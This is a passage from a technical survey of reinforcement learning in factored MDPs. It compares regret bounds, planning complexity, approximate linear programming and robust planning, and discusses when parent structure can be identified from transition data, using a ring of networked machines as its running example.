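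Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020) improved the dependence on the number of variables with the algorithm FMDP-BF, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*. They prove that the variance of the next state's value splits exactly into one contribution per variable. Over an episode, the contributions from all the variables add up to at most H² on average.

To see why this helps, write σ²_{i,t} for the contribution of variable i at step t. The main part of the regret is of order

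$$\sum_{t}\sum_{i} \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{i,t}}{N_i(c_{i,t})}} \le \sqrt{\sum_{t,i}\sigma^2_{i,t}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t,i}\frac{1}{N_i(c_{i,t})}}$$

The variables' combined variance is at most about H² per episode, and there are T/H episodes, so the first sum on the right is at most about HT. Each of the d variables contributes about L ln T to the second sum, for a total of about dL ln T. The product of their square roots is √(dHLT), up to logarithms. If the H² bound applied to each variable separately, the result would be d√(HLT), which is the bound for F-EULER and is larger by a factor of √d.

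The table gives the leading term for each algorithm, omitting logarithms and the regret from learning the rewards. Each variable has L contexts (with the action included) and W values, and the total reward per step lies between 0 and 1.

| Algorithm | Source | Regret | On the ring | How it finds its policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCRL-Factored | Osband and Van Roy | Hd√(WLT) | 94 H√T | Search over a set of factored MDPs |
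| Posterior sampling | Osband and Van Roy | Hd√(WLT), on average over the prior | 94 H√T | Planner only |
| F-UCBVI | Tian and colleagues | Hd√(LT) | 66 H√T | Sweep over every state |
| F-EULER | Tian and colleagues | d√(HLT) | 66 √(HT) | Sweep over every state |
| FMDP-BF | Chen and colleagues | √(dHLT) | 21 √(HT) | Sweep over every state |

The comparison between 94 and 3,400 needs revising because flat learners have also improved. Tian and colleagues cite several flat algorithms with regret of order √(HSAT), which no algorithm can beat across all MDPs. For an MDP the size of the ring, that is 106√(HT). The best factored bound is smaller by a factor of five rather than 36, which reduces the number of steps needed by a factor of about 26. This is the number of rows in the flat table (11,264) divided by the number in all the local tables (440). For a ring of thirty machines, the ratio is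 about 9 million.

These leading terms describe the regret only once T is large enough to make the lower-order terms negligible. Tian and colleagues note that factored algorithms need a T polynomial in the sizes of the local tables, whereas flat algorithms generally need a larger T, polynomial in S and A.

A regret bound also gives a sample complexity. If the learner stops after some number of episodes and picks one of the policies it used at random, the expected loss of that policy is the average regret per episode. For FMDP-BF, this falls to ε after about dLH²/ε² episodes. To lose at most 1% of the highest possible reward, the ring's administrator would need on the order of 4.4 million episodes, against 113 million for the best flat learner, before constants and logarithms. (The flat rate that Steier reports has H³ in place of H² because it allows the transition probabilities to change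 from one step of the episode to the next.)

### Learning without resets

In the average-reward setting, the system runs continuously instead of resetting every H steps, just as it would for a real administrator. UCRL-Factored extends to this setting, but its third step is still a problem because it requires searching a continuous family of MDPs, which is harder than planning in one.

Xu and Tewari's algorithm DORL turns that search into an ordinary planning problem. At each step of an enlarged MDP, the learner chooses both an action and a target state. In each local table, DORL then shifts as much probability towards that table's part of the target as the uncertainty allows. In their example, a variable has estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for its three values, with error margins of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. If the target is the second value, DORL subtracts each margin from its probability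 and adds the total, 0.2, to the second entry, which gives 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15.

The enlarged MDP is still factored, and each variable gains only one parent, its own part of the target. On the ring, this raises the number of contexts per machine from 44 to 88. The planner solves this MDP, and the learner carries out the action and ignores the target. If the margins contain the true probabilities, the enlarged MDP's best average reward is at least the real MDP's, because the learner could always name the most valuable state as its target. DORL also changes its policy rarely, calling the planner at most about √(3LT) times, or about 11,500 times in the first million steps on the ring.

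Combining 11 actions with 1,024 targets makes 11,264 actions, and Rosenberg and Mansour point out that almost all existing planners for factored MDPs assume a small set of actions. Their variant, NFA-DORL, splits each real step into d + 2 smaller ones. The learner first picks the action and then names a target value for one variable at a time, so it never has to choose among more than 11 options. The later choices have more power because the learner names each target after seeing how the previous variables turned out, but Rosenberg and Mansour show that the regret bound stays of the same order.

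All of these bounds contain the diameter, which can be a bad measure of difficulty for a factored system. Xu and Tewari give an example with two independent components, each of which moves one place forwards or backwards around a circle of four positions at each step. Both positions switch between odd and even at each step, so the pair can never get from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The diameter is therefore infinite and the bounds are vacuous, even though a learner could easily learn each component separately.

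The regret bound for Xu and Tewari's FSRL algorithm depends on the "factored span" Q, which is the sum, over all state variables, of the largest difference in long-run value that changing that variable alone can make. Q is at least the ordinary span and at most d times it, where d is the number of state variables. But FSRL has to search over plausible MDPs subject to a limit on Q, and Xu and Tewari know of no efficient way to do that.

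*Improved Exploration in Factored Average-Reward MDPs* (Talebi, Jonsson and Maillard, 2020) presents the other algorithm, DBN-UCRL, which uses a separate error margin for each probability in the local tables. Its bound replaces D with a local "factored diameter" for each variable and context, and W with the number of next values possible there. Replacing W hardly matters on the ring. A machine is certain to come up when the administrator reboots it, so it has one possible next value instead of two, but only in 4 of its 44 contexts. Replacing D can matter a great deal, since the factored diameter can be exponentially smaller than D. When a system consists of independent parts, the regret of DBN-UCRL is at most the sum of the regrets the parts would incur separately.

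| Algorithm | Source | Regret | On the ring | How it finds its policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DORL | Xu and Tewari | Dd√(WLT) | 94 D√T | Planner that accepts factored actions |
| Posterior sampling | Xu and Tewari | Dd√(WLT), on average over the prior | 94 D√T | Planner only |
| NFA-DORL | Rosenberg and Mansour | Dd√(WLT) | 94 D√T | Planner only |
| FSRL | Xu and Tewari | Q√(WLT) | 9.4 Q√T | Constrained search over a set of MDPs |
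| DBN-UCRL | Talebi and colleagues | At most Dd√(WLT) | At most 92 D√T | Efficient planning left aside |

The H in the previous table is part of the problem's definition, while the D in this one is a property of the system that the learner usually doesn't know, so the two are not interchangeable.

The computation in the last column matters as much as the regret. F-EULER performs on the order of d × S² × A × H operations to update its policy, which is about 115 million times H for the ring and infeasible for thirty machines. The family of algorithms with the best episodic bound currently in the table therefore saves data but not computation. DORL, NFA-DORL and posterior sampling leave the hard computation to the planner, which may have to return an approximate answer.

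Xu and Tewari tested this with an approximate planner on rings and three-legged networks of four and seven machines. Posterior sampling and DORL both found near-optimal policies and had lower regret than factored Rmax. The comparison involved a lot of tuning. For factored Rmax, the best threshold for calling a context known was 300 or 500 visits, far below what the theory requires. For DORL, the proof sets a constant to 18, but the best value in the experiments was about 0.03, which makes the main part of each error margin about 24 times narrower. The regret bound does not cover DORL with that setting, so the experiments are better evidence for the algorithm's design than for its theorem.

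### How much regret is unavoidable

Without a lower bound, we can't tell whether the remaining factors are inherent to the problem or come from the proofs. Lower bounds for factored MDPs depend on the structure, and some structures are easy. If no action affects any variable, for instance, the learner only has to find out which actions yield reward. Tian and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(HLT) for structures in which every variable has at least three values and depends on itself and on some part of the action. This bound doesn't grow with the number of variables, d. They consider their upper bound a match because d is at most log₂ S, and they ignore logarithmic factors. That standard is lenient for factored MDPs, since the structure is meant to replace S with something closer to its logarithm.

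Rosenberg and Mansour prove that some dependence on d is unavoidable. Their lower bound is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\log d}\, W^m\, |A|\, T}$$

where |A| is the number of actions. It builds on the multi-armed bandit, a decision problem with a single state in which the learner repeatedly picks one of |A| actions with unknown average payoffs. Any algorithm must lose on the order of √(|A|t) over t rounds of some bandit problem. The idea is to hide dW^m unrelated bandits in one factored MDP and let the learner face only one at a time.

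The difficulty is that one step in a factored system normally adds data to every local table at once. Rosenberg and Mansour prevent this with a construction that divides time into blocks of 2 + log d steps. At the start of a block, log d random bits select one of d locations. The m variables starting at that location take random values from 1 to W, and all others are set to 0. The location and the m values identify one of the dW^m bandits. The learner's next action counts as a choice in that bandit, and its payoff appears in a single "reward bit". The other d − 1 reward bits stay at 0 because at least one of their parents is 0.

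The remaining steps determine the learner's reward by combining the d bits in pairs, because a single reward term that depended on all d bits would need d parents. Each new bit is the OR of two earlier bits. After about log d rounds only two bits are left, and the reward depends on those. No variable needs more than 1 + max(m, log d) parents.

Each bandit comes up about T/(dW^m(2 + log d)) times. Adding up the unavoidable losses gives

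$$dW^m \times \sqrt{\frac{|A|\,T}{dW^m\,(2+\log d)}} = \sqrt{\frac{dW^m\,|A|\,T}{2+\log d}}$$

which is the stated bound.

The clear advance in this lower bound is the factor of √(d/log d). Rosenberg and Mansour call it the first lower bound to show that regret must grow exponentially with the number of parents, but Tian and colleagues' bound, as stated, already has that property because L is exponential in m.

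They also say that their result matches the upper bound of Chen and colleagues and so settles the optimal regret for known structure. This is right for episodic problems, with some qualifications. The theorem itself covers the average-reward setting, and its bound contains neither a horizon nor a diameter. To introduce a horizon, they sketch a version with episodes of H steps, in which the learner makes one bandit choice and then receives the same payoff until the episode ends. Each mistake loses about H times as much reward, but the learner makes only T/H choices, so the bound gains a factor of √H. Its dependence on d, H, |A| and T then matches that of √(dHLT), up to logarithms.

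The bounds agree less closely in W^m. The variables in the construction have W + 1 values, counting the 0, so the number of contexts in Chen and colleagues' bound is closer to (W + 1)^m. For W = 2 and m = 10, this leaves a gap of a factor of about 7.6 in the regret. The logarithm in Chen and colleagues' bound can also matter, because it includes log(SA), which grows in proportion to d. For the ring, log(SA) adds only about 9 to a logarithm that is already larger, but in a system with thousands of variables it would contribute almost another factor of √d.

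The lower bound also does not apply to every sparse system. Its hard cases have variables with at least 1 + log d parents, which is more than four for ten machines, while the ring's machines have two. Tian and colleagues' theorem does not cover the ring either, because the ring's machines have only two values. A learner might therefore achieve lower regret than 21√(HT) on rings and other local networks, given how much it can learn in parallel.

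In the average-reward setting, the known upper and lower bounds do not match. Xu and Tewari prove a lower bound of order √(span × LT), which includes connectedness but not the number of variables, while Rosenberg and Mansour's lower bound includes the number of variables but not connectedness. The closest upper bound, Q√(WLT) for FSRL, exceeds Xu and Tewari's lower bound by a factor of √(QW) on their hard cases. Even in the episodic setting, Rosenberg and Mansour left open whether an algorithm that relies only on a planner can achieve the optimal regret, and they expected this to be difficult.

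## Planning with a factored model

A planner uses the estimated local tables to decide which machine the administrator should reboot. The regret bounds do not include the time this takes. For ten machines, the planner can go through all 1,024 states, but a hundred machines have about 10^30 states, so the planner must exploit the structure too. This is much harder in planning than in estimation.

### Why a small model can have a large solution

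The next state of machine 10 depends on machines 9 and 10. Its state two steps ahead also depends on machine 8, which affects machine 9 in the first step. Its state after t steps depends on t + 1 machines, up to all ten after nine steps. The value function adds up rewards over all future steps, so it depends on every machine even if the administrator never reboots anything.

The value function also does not split into one term per machine. A working left neighbour raises a machine's chance of being up at the next step by 0.4 if the machine is up now, but by only 0.04 if it is down. Further ahead, such interactions involve three machines, then four, and so on. Guestrin and colleagues warn that the value function may not keep the model's structure, even in trivial factored MDPs.

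The optimal policy has the same problem. If machines 3 and 7 are both down, the administrator has to compare how much each would harm its successors while it stays down, and this depends on which successors are still up. On a ring, the best choice may depend on the status of every machine.

However, distant machines have little effect on each other. If the administrator does nothing, changing the state of machine 1 changes machine 10's chance of being up nine steps later by at most 0.4^9, or about 0.00026. A compact approximation may therefore work well on the ring, even though an exact solution may not be compact.

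### How hard planning is in the worst case

Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, studied the problem of deciding whether, given a compact model, some plan reaches a goal with at least a stated probability. He proved that this problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Some problems in that class provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. If the plan may take only polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, or one of the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory.

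A plan that exists may still be too large to write down. Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (2013), in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains*, a 1997 paper that went online in 2013, therefore also asked whether a plan of polynomial size exists:

| Kind of plan | Factored model | Flat model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any plan | EXP-complete | P-complete |
| Any plan with polynomially many steps | PSPACE-complete | P-complete |
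| Small plan with loops | PSPACE-complete | P-complete |
| Small plan with branches but no loops | NP^PP-complete | P-complete |
| Small fixed sequence of actions | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete |

(EXP is another name for EXPTIME, and P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.) The flat column looks much better partly because its input is so much larger. For the ring, "polynomial" in that column means polynomial in the size of a table with 11.5 million free numbers.

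NP^PP contains the problems that a computer could solve by guessing an answer and then checking it with a probabilistic calculation. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that this check is itself hard. They take a logical formula with n variables and build a system that sets the variables at random, then reaches the goal if their values satisfy the formula. The probability of success is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, and deciding whether this is at least one half is a standard hard problem. An administrator who only needed the probability to within a percentage point could instead simulate the plan many times. Finding a good plan is hard even in the special case of deterministic planning, where chance plays no part.

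Goldsmith and colleagues note that translating the goal problem into one with discounted rewards may require a discount factor exponentially close to 1. The EXPTIME result therefore does not directly rule out fast planning at γ = 0.9, where rewards after the first 44 steps contribute less than 1% of the highest possible value.

The regret theorems that assume a planner still hold, but no polynomial-time planner can find an optimal policy for every factored MDP, so learning is fast only on systems where planning is tractable. If an approximate planner's policies always lose a fixed fraction of the achievable reward, they add regret that grows in proportion to T, however accurate the tables become. With a 6% loss, over a million steps the administrator loses as much reward as an optimal policy earns in 60,000 steps.

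### Approximate linear programming

The optimal value function of an MDP is the solution of a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

$$\min_V \sum_s \alpha(s) V(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \;\text{ for all } s, a$$

The weights α(s) can be any positive numbers. For the ring, this program has 1,024 unknowns and 11,264 constraints.

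Approximate linear programming replaces V with a weighted sum, V(s) = Σ_j w_j h_j(s), of basis functions h_j that each depend on only a few variables. The simplest choice for the ring is a constant plus one function per machine, equal to 1 if that machine is up and 0 otherwise. The program then has only 11 unknown weights, but it still has 11,264 constraints, each with a sum over 1,024 next states.

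The sum over next states is easy to replace with ten table lookups. For example, the expected next value of machine 4's basis function is the probability that machine 4 will be up, which is an entry in its local table.

The number of constraints takes more work. For a given action, the constraints hold in every state if they hold in the state that comes closest to violating them, so the planner needs

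$$0 \ge \max_s \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_j w_j \big(\gamma\, g_j(s,a) - h_j(s)\big) \Big]$$

where g_j is the expected next value of h_j. On the ring, every term involves at most two neighbouring machines. Guestrin and colleagues use this to find the maximum by variable elimination, which removes one machine at a time. Machine 10 shares terms only with machines 9 and 1. For each of the four combinations of those two, the planner works out whether the total is larger with machine 10 up or down, and stores the larger total. These four numbers replace all the terms that contained machine 10. The planner then removes machine 9 in the same way, and so on until only the overall maximum remains.

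The weights are unknown until the linear program is solved, so the planner can't determine beforehand which total is larger. For each stored number, it adds an unknown u and two constraints that make u at least as large as the "up" total and the "down" total. Guestrin and colleagues prove that this program is equivalent to the one with a constraint for every state and action.

In the four-machine example, this construction increases the number of constraints in the program from 80 to 204. But it reduces the number from 11,264 to 1,242 for ten machines, and from 33 billion to about 10,900 for thirty.

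This can be impractical even when each variable has few parents, because the computation grows exponentially with the induced width, the largest number of other variables that a stored table has to cover during elimination. The induced width is two on the ring. If 100 machines formed a 10 × 10 grid, each with itself and its direct neighbours as parents, no machine would have more than five parents, but some stored table would have to cover at least ten machines. The induced width also depends on the order of elimination. Finding the best order is NP-hard, although good heuristics exist.

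### How good the approximate policies are

Guestrin and colleagues solved problems with more than 10^40 states. Their policy-iteration algorithm uses the same elimination technique, and its running time on one-way rings fit a cubic polynomial in the number of machines.

The true loss was measurable only on networks of up to ten machines, where the exact optimum could still be computed. On a ring of eight, with basis functions for neighbouring pairs of machines, the approximate value function was off by about 10%, but the policy lost only 6%. On a star-shaped network with one server and up to six clients, the value error was 12% and the policy was optimal. A policy can be closer to optimal than the value function it is derived from because it depends only on which action has the highest estimated value.

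Approximate linear programming has no useful general guarantee on the policy computed from its weights. What the planner can do is check the result afterwards. The Bellman error β is the largest difference, over all states, between V(s) and the value obtained by looking one step ahead and then using V. If the policy picks the action that looks best under V, its loss is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma}$$

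At the discount factor of 0.95 used in these experiments, that is 38 times β. Variable elimination can also compute β without listing the states, provided each action directly affects only a few variables. In the large experiments, β grew very slowly with the number of states, which is encouraging, but policy loss was measured only on small networks.

### Polynomial time when the value function is local

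Deng, Devic and Juba (2022), in *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions*, turned this kind of planning into a learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time and needs no separate planner. They assume that the optimal value function at every step of an episode is exactly a weighted sum of known local basis functions. The algorithm must also be given an elimination order with small induced width, and the number of actions must be manageable.

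The next values of the variables need not be independent, because the expected next value of a basis function depends only on the joint distribution of the few variables it contains. Deng and colleagues give the example of a grid with moving objects, where an object in one cell can't be in another at the same time. If the only reward is a penalty for collisions and a safe policy exists, the optimal value is zero everywhere, which any basis can represent.

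Their algorithm is a version of UCRL-Factored, so it has to find the best policy over all plausible models. No polynomial-time method is known for this in general. Part of the difficulty is that the unknown probabilities multiply both one another and the unknown weights. Deng and colleagues avoid having to optimise everything together by using a separation oracle, a procedure that takes a proposed set of weights and either accepts it or returns a constraint that it violates. The oracle works as follows:

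1. For each basis function and context, choose the most optimistic plausible distribution. If the weight is positive, this moves as much probability as the data allow towards next values where the basis function is high, and if it is negative, towards values where it is low. Only the sign of the weight matters, so the learner can compute both versions in advance.
2. Insert these probabilities into the constraints.
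3. For each action and step of the episode, use variable elimination to find the state that violates its constraint the most.
4. If no constraint is violated, accept the weights. Otherwise return the violated constraint.

The ellipsoid method keeps an ellipsoid that contains the solution and, in each round, submits its centre to the oracle. If the oracle returns a violated constraint, the method discards the side of the ellipsoid that the constraint rules out and encloses the remainder in a smaller ellipsoid. The number of rounds is polynomial in the horizon and the number of basis functions, even though the program has a constraint for every state.

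The regret still grows like √T. The bound depends on the size of the weights and basis functions instead of the diameter, and has an extra factor for estimating joint distributions of several variables. The proof seems to need a slightly stronger assumption than the theorem states. The theorem assumes that the basis can represent the real system's value function exactly, but the proof also assumes this for the optimistic model.

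The restrictive assumption is that the basis functions fit the value function exactly. Guestrin and colleagues' 10% error on the eight-machine ring suggests that even basis functions over pairs of neighbouring machines are not sufficient there. A basis function over all the machines would fit, but would make the computation exponential again. Deng and colleagues cite a 2022 result that learning with a linear value function is intractable in general, so some assumption of this kind is necessary.

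### Planning for the worst plausible model

All these methods can produce a policy that looks good only because some table entries are wrong. Robust planning guards against this by replacing each row of a local table with a set of plausible distributions and maximising the value under the worst of them. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* applies this to factored models. For every state, its planner repeatedly solves

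$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P_1,\dots,P_d} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \prod_{i=1}^d P_i(s'_i)\, V(s') \Big]$$

where each P_i ranges over the plausible distributions for variable i in its current context.

The minimum is awkward to compute because the expression being minimized multiplies unknown probabilities. But if all the tables except one are fixed, the expression is linear in the remaining one, so some worst case puts every table at an extreme point of its set. If each of ten machines has an up-probability that lies in an interval, the planner only needs to try the 1,024 combinations of interval endpoints for each state and action. When variables have more than two values, even a single set can have exponentially many extreme points.

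An option that takes less computation is to allow some impossible distributions as well. This can only lower the computed worst case, so the resulting guarantee remains valid but may be too pessimistic. Suppose one machine's up-probability is between 0.2 and 0.6 and another's is between 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying the endpoints gives an interval for each of the four joint outcomes, such as 0.02 to 0.18 for both machines being up. These intervals allow probabilities of 0.18 for both up, 0.14 for only the first, 0.24 for only the second and 0.44 for neither. The second machine would then be up with probability 0.42, which is above its limit of 0.3.

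McCormick envelopes, a technique from 1976, exclude this case. They replace each product pq with a new unknown h and add four linear inequalities that relate h to p and q. One of them comes from multiplying out (p − 0.2)(q − 0.1) ≥ 0, which must hold because neither factor can be negative. If h is 0.18, the inequalities hold only when p is 0.6 and q is 0.3.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker tested these methods on seven problems, allowing each local probability to vary by 0.025. To the precision reported, McCormick envelopes gave the exact worst-case value in every problem, while multiplying endpoints gave values 8% to 36% worse. On the aircraft problem described earlier, trying all the extreme points took 42 minutes and McCormick envelopes took 44 seconds.

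### What the robust guarantee is worth

To learn a robust policy, Schnitzer and colleagues compute a confidence interval for every local probability and divide the permitted failure probability among the intervals. If every interval contains the true probability, the policy's real value is at least its computed worst-case value. This guarantee holds at the chosen confidence level for any number of samples fixed in advance. With little data, the guaranteed value may be too low to be useful, but it is still valid, whereas a sample-complexity bound gives no guarantee until the learner has enough data. The proof does not divide the failure probability among different stopping times, so it doesn't cover checking the guaranteed value after every trajectory and stopping once it is high enough.

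The next table gives the number of trajectories that factored learners needed to match the guarantee a flat robust learner reached after a million:

| Problem | Adding L1 errors | Multiplying endpoints | McCormick envelopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock trading | 550,000 | 150,000 | 70,000 |
| Frozen lake with two agents | 120,000 | 36,000 | 16,000 |
| SysAdmin, two-way ring | 750,000 | 45,000 | 13,000 |
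| Two delivery drones | 9,600 | 21,000 | 1,300 |

On the SysAdmin ring, the best factored learner needed about 77 times less data than the flat one. Factoring alone explains little of this, since the factored learner that added L1 errors needed only a quarter less data than the flat one. The drone result is more striking but rests on a low bar, since the factored learners only had to match the flat learner's guarantee of a 7% chance of a safe delivery. The drone problem is also an exception to the paper's statement that intervals consistently beat L1 sets, because multiplying interval endpoints needed more than twice as much data as using L1 sets.

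Schnitzer and colleagues motivate their method partly by noting that a flat model must divide the failure probability among many more unknowns, which widens its confidence intervals. This effect is probably small. On the ten-machine ring, a flat model has about 6.3 million possible transitions, while the local tables have 840 entries. For a probability near one half, dividing the same failure probability among 6.3 million intervals instead of 840 requires only about 60% more visits to reach the same width. Most of the factored method's advantage must come from using each transition to update every local table.

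The robust planner still goes through every state, up to 262,144 in these experiments. Earlier robust planners for factored models used basis functions to avoid this, but Schnitzer and colleagues point out that those methods give no formal lower bound on the policy's performance.

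## What transition data can reveal about the parents

Every method so far is given the list of parents. A learner without that list has to infer it from recorded transitions, which is not always possible, however many transitions it has. To set aside the problem of too little data, suppose for now that the learner has unlimited transitions and so knows exactly how often each state, action and next state occur together. The parents are identifiable if these frequencies determine them.

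### When the smallest parent set is unique

For a given variable, such as machine 4 in the ring, a set of current variables is sufficient if, given their values and the action, the other current variables do not change the probabilities of that variable's next value. For machine 4, machines 3 and 4 form a sufficient set, and so does any larger set that contains both. Statisticians call a sufficient set a Markov blanket. A problem would arise if two quite different sets were both sufficient, because the data would give no basis for choosing between them.

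This can't happen if every combination of current values and actions occurs in the data. In that case, if two sets U and V are both sufficient, so is their intersection. To prove it, fix an action and write f(s) for the distribution of machine 4's next value from state s. Let s and t be any two states that agree on the variables in U ∩ V. Build a third state h that takes its values from s for the variables in U and from t for all the others. Then h agrees with s on U. It also agrees with t on V, because the variables in V but not in U come from t, and those in both sets have the same value in s and t. Therefore

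$$f(s) = f(h) = f(t)$$

where the first equality holds because U is sufficient and the second because V is. So f depends only on the variables in U ∩ V. Intersecting all the sufficient sets in this way leaves one smallest set, which every other sufficient set contains.

For example, {3, 4, 7} and {3, 4, 9} are both sufficient for machine 4. Consider three states in which machines 3 and 4 are the same. Machines 7 and 9 are both up in s and both down in t, while in h machine 7 is up and machine 9 is down. Moving from s to h shows that machine 9 is irrelevant, and moving from h to t shows the same for machine 7.

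Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, surveys this "intersection property" and stresses that it does not hold for every probability distribution. It needs some condition on which combinations of values occur, and the simplest is that all of them do. *Decoupled Causal Discovery* (2026) uses the property in the same way to prove that the smallest Markov blanket is unique.

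The result also gives a simple test for parents. Machine j is a parent of machine 4 exactly when the set of all machines except j is not sufficient, meaning that changing j while holding the others fixed can change machine 4's next-value probabilities. The ring therefore needs only 10 × 10 = 100 tests, with no search over sets of parents. The test also works for exclusive-or dependence, where neither of two parents has a visible effect when the other is ignored.

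Time order then settles the direction of every edge, since a machine's next state can't affect its current one. Without a time order, data can leave the directions undetermined. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that when n two-valued variables have no conditional independences among them, a network built on any of the n! orderings can generate the same distribution. For ten variables, that is about 3.6 million networks. *A polynomial-time algorithm for learning nonparametric causal graphs* (Gao, Ding and Aragam, 2020) points out that once the order is known, finding the graph reduces to choosing the relevant predictors for each variable.

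### Variables that always move together

The proof uses coverage only once, to make sure that the data contain h. If h never occurs, the argument can break down.

Suppose the logging software records only the steps at which machines 6 and 7 are both up or both down. In this log, if machine 8 is up, it stays up with probability 0.9 when both are up and 0.5 when both are down. The true parent set, {7, 8}, fits the data perfectly, and so does {6, 8}, but their intersection, {8}, does not. More records of the same kind won't help, because distinguishing {7, 8} from {6, 8} requires states in which only one of machines 6 and 7 is up.

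The one-machine-at-a-time test does even worse here. Machines 6 and 7 each add nothing once the other is known, so the test rejects both. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes the same failure in the PC algorithm, a standard method that deletes a link whenever it finds two variables to be independent given some others. If X determines Y exactly and Y affects Z, the algorithm deletes both X and Y as neighbours of Z. A learner can catch this mistake by checking whether the variables it kept predict as well as the complete state does, but this check doesn't identify which variable to restore.

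This can also happen when the variables aren't equal. Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, gives an example in which A is spread evenly over the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and B is A plus a disturbance of at most 0.3. A third variable, X, is 10 plus noise if B is positive and just noise if B is negative. A and B always have the same sign, and only the sign affects X, so either one is sufficient to predict X. Peters knew of no method that could recover the correct graph from such data.

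The proof works without full coverage if the data contain a chain of states from s to t in which each step leaves all of U or all of V unchanged. Suppose machines 6 and 7 are never both down, but the other three combinations occur. If {6, 8} and {7, 8} were both sufficient, machine 8 would have to behave the same in all three, because each of the other two combinations differs from "both up" in only one machine. Its behavior differs, so the data still single out machine 7. Peters proves that a chain condition of this kind is necessary and sufficient when the variables have a continuous density.

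Adding earlier states to the list of candidate parents can create redundancy of its own. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, give an example with two variables and no noise, in which X affects Y but Y does not affect X:

$$X_t = 3.9\,X_{t-1}(1 - X_{t-1}), \qquad Y_t = 3.7\,Y_{t-1}(1 - Y_{t-1} - 0.2\,X_{t-1})$$

Two successive values of Y are enough to work out X. Granger's test, which measures whether one series helps predict another, would therefore miss the true edge from X to Y, since Y's own past makes X redundant. A learner that uses only the current X and Y as candidate parents avoids this problem. Butler and colleagues conclude that the test would produce a false edge from Y to X. By their own definition it wouldn't, because Y would have to improve on a prediction that already uses the past of X, and that prediction is already perfect.

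### Actions that follow a fixed rule

When nobody reboots a machine in the ring, each of the 1,024 states has a positive probability of coming next, so random transitions can cover all the states. Whether the data also cover every action depends on whoever chooses the actions.

Consider a thermostat that turns the heater on exactly when the room is cold. The log shows that a cold room with the heater on is warm at the next step 90% of the time, and that a warm room with the heater off stays warm 70% of the time. Perhaps the heater is responsible. Or perhaps it is broken, and the room is cold only at dawn, just before the sun reaches it. The two explanations give the following chances of a warm room at the next step:

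| Room now | Heater | In the log? | If only heating matters | If only the current temperature matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cold | on | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| warm | off | yes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| cold | off | no | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| warm | on | no | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The explanations differ only in the rows that the thermostat never produces. If both temperature and heating matter, the two missing numbers could be anything from 0 to 1. An administrator who always reboots the lowest-numbered machine that is down leaves similar gaps. The log has no record of what happens when machine 3 is down and nobody reboots anything.

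### Hidden causes

The uniqueness theorem is about prediction, and it holds even if something important is missing from the log. But the smallest set sufficient for prediction may then include variables that have no effect.

Suppose an air conditioner that nobody monitors cools machines 2 and 8. The probabilities below cover only steps at which machines 7 and 8 are up and the administrator reboots nothing. The air conditioner is broken at 20% of these steps, and each breakdown lasts a long time. Machine 2 is down 60% of the time during a breakdown and 10% of the time otherwise. Machine 8 stays up with probability 0.4 during a breakdown and 0.9 otherwise. The air conditioner is broken with probability 0.6 if machine 2 is down and 0.1 if it is up. Machine 8 therefore stays up with probability 0.60 if machine 2 is down and 0.85 if it is up. The data thus support an edge from machine 2 to machine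 8, and more data will strengthen that support, although repairing machine 2 would not help machine 8.

In *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025) assume that there are no hidden common causes when they show that an agent can identify the edges of an MDP from its trajectories. They note that conditioning on the recorded variables cannot remove the false dependence such a cause creates.

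The air conditioner creates false edges because its condition persists from one step to the next. A power surge that hits two machines in one step and leaves no trace makes their next states dependent, but it doesn't create false edges between steps. A persistent hidden cause can also be detected from the data, because it makes the state non-Markov. Whether machine 2 was down three steps ago will typically help predict machine 8, even when the learner knows the complete current state.

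Some methods allow for hidden causes. Butler and colleagues describe LPCMCI, which can mark two variables as sharing an unrecorded cause but does not identify that cause. Such methods need much more computation, which usually limits them to modest numbers of variables.

Hidden causes can also affect the actions. In *A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning* (Andersen and Zhao, 2025), a shipping company's staff set container prices partly on what they hear about competitors' prices, which the company does not record. Those prices also affect its bookings. To see how misleading this can be, suppose competitors are expensive in half of all weeks. The staff charge a high price in 90% of those weeks and in 10% of the others. The chance of filling the ship is:

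| | Competitors expensive | Competitors cheap | In the log | If the price is chosen by coin toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High price | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| Low price | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.7 |

Raising the price always lowers the chance of a full ship by 0.2. In the log, however, ships are fuller when prices are high, because the staff mostly charge high prices when competitors are expensive.

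Andersen and Zhao show that no choice of recorded state variables can fix this. In their simulations, a policy learned from such data could earn less than the policy that produced the data. They also show that adding a variable to the state can do harm. In one of their examples, ship capacity depends on port congestion, which affects prices, and on an unrecorded market trend, which affects bookings. Among weeks with the same capacity, price and trend become linked even if they are otherwise unrelated. The previous price is therefore a valid state on its own but not when combined with capacity.

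### Recording too slowly

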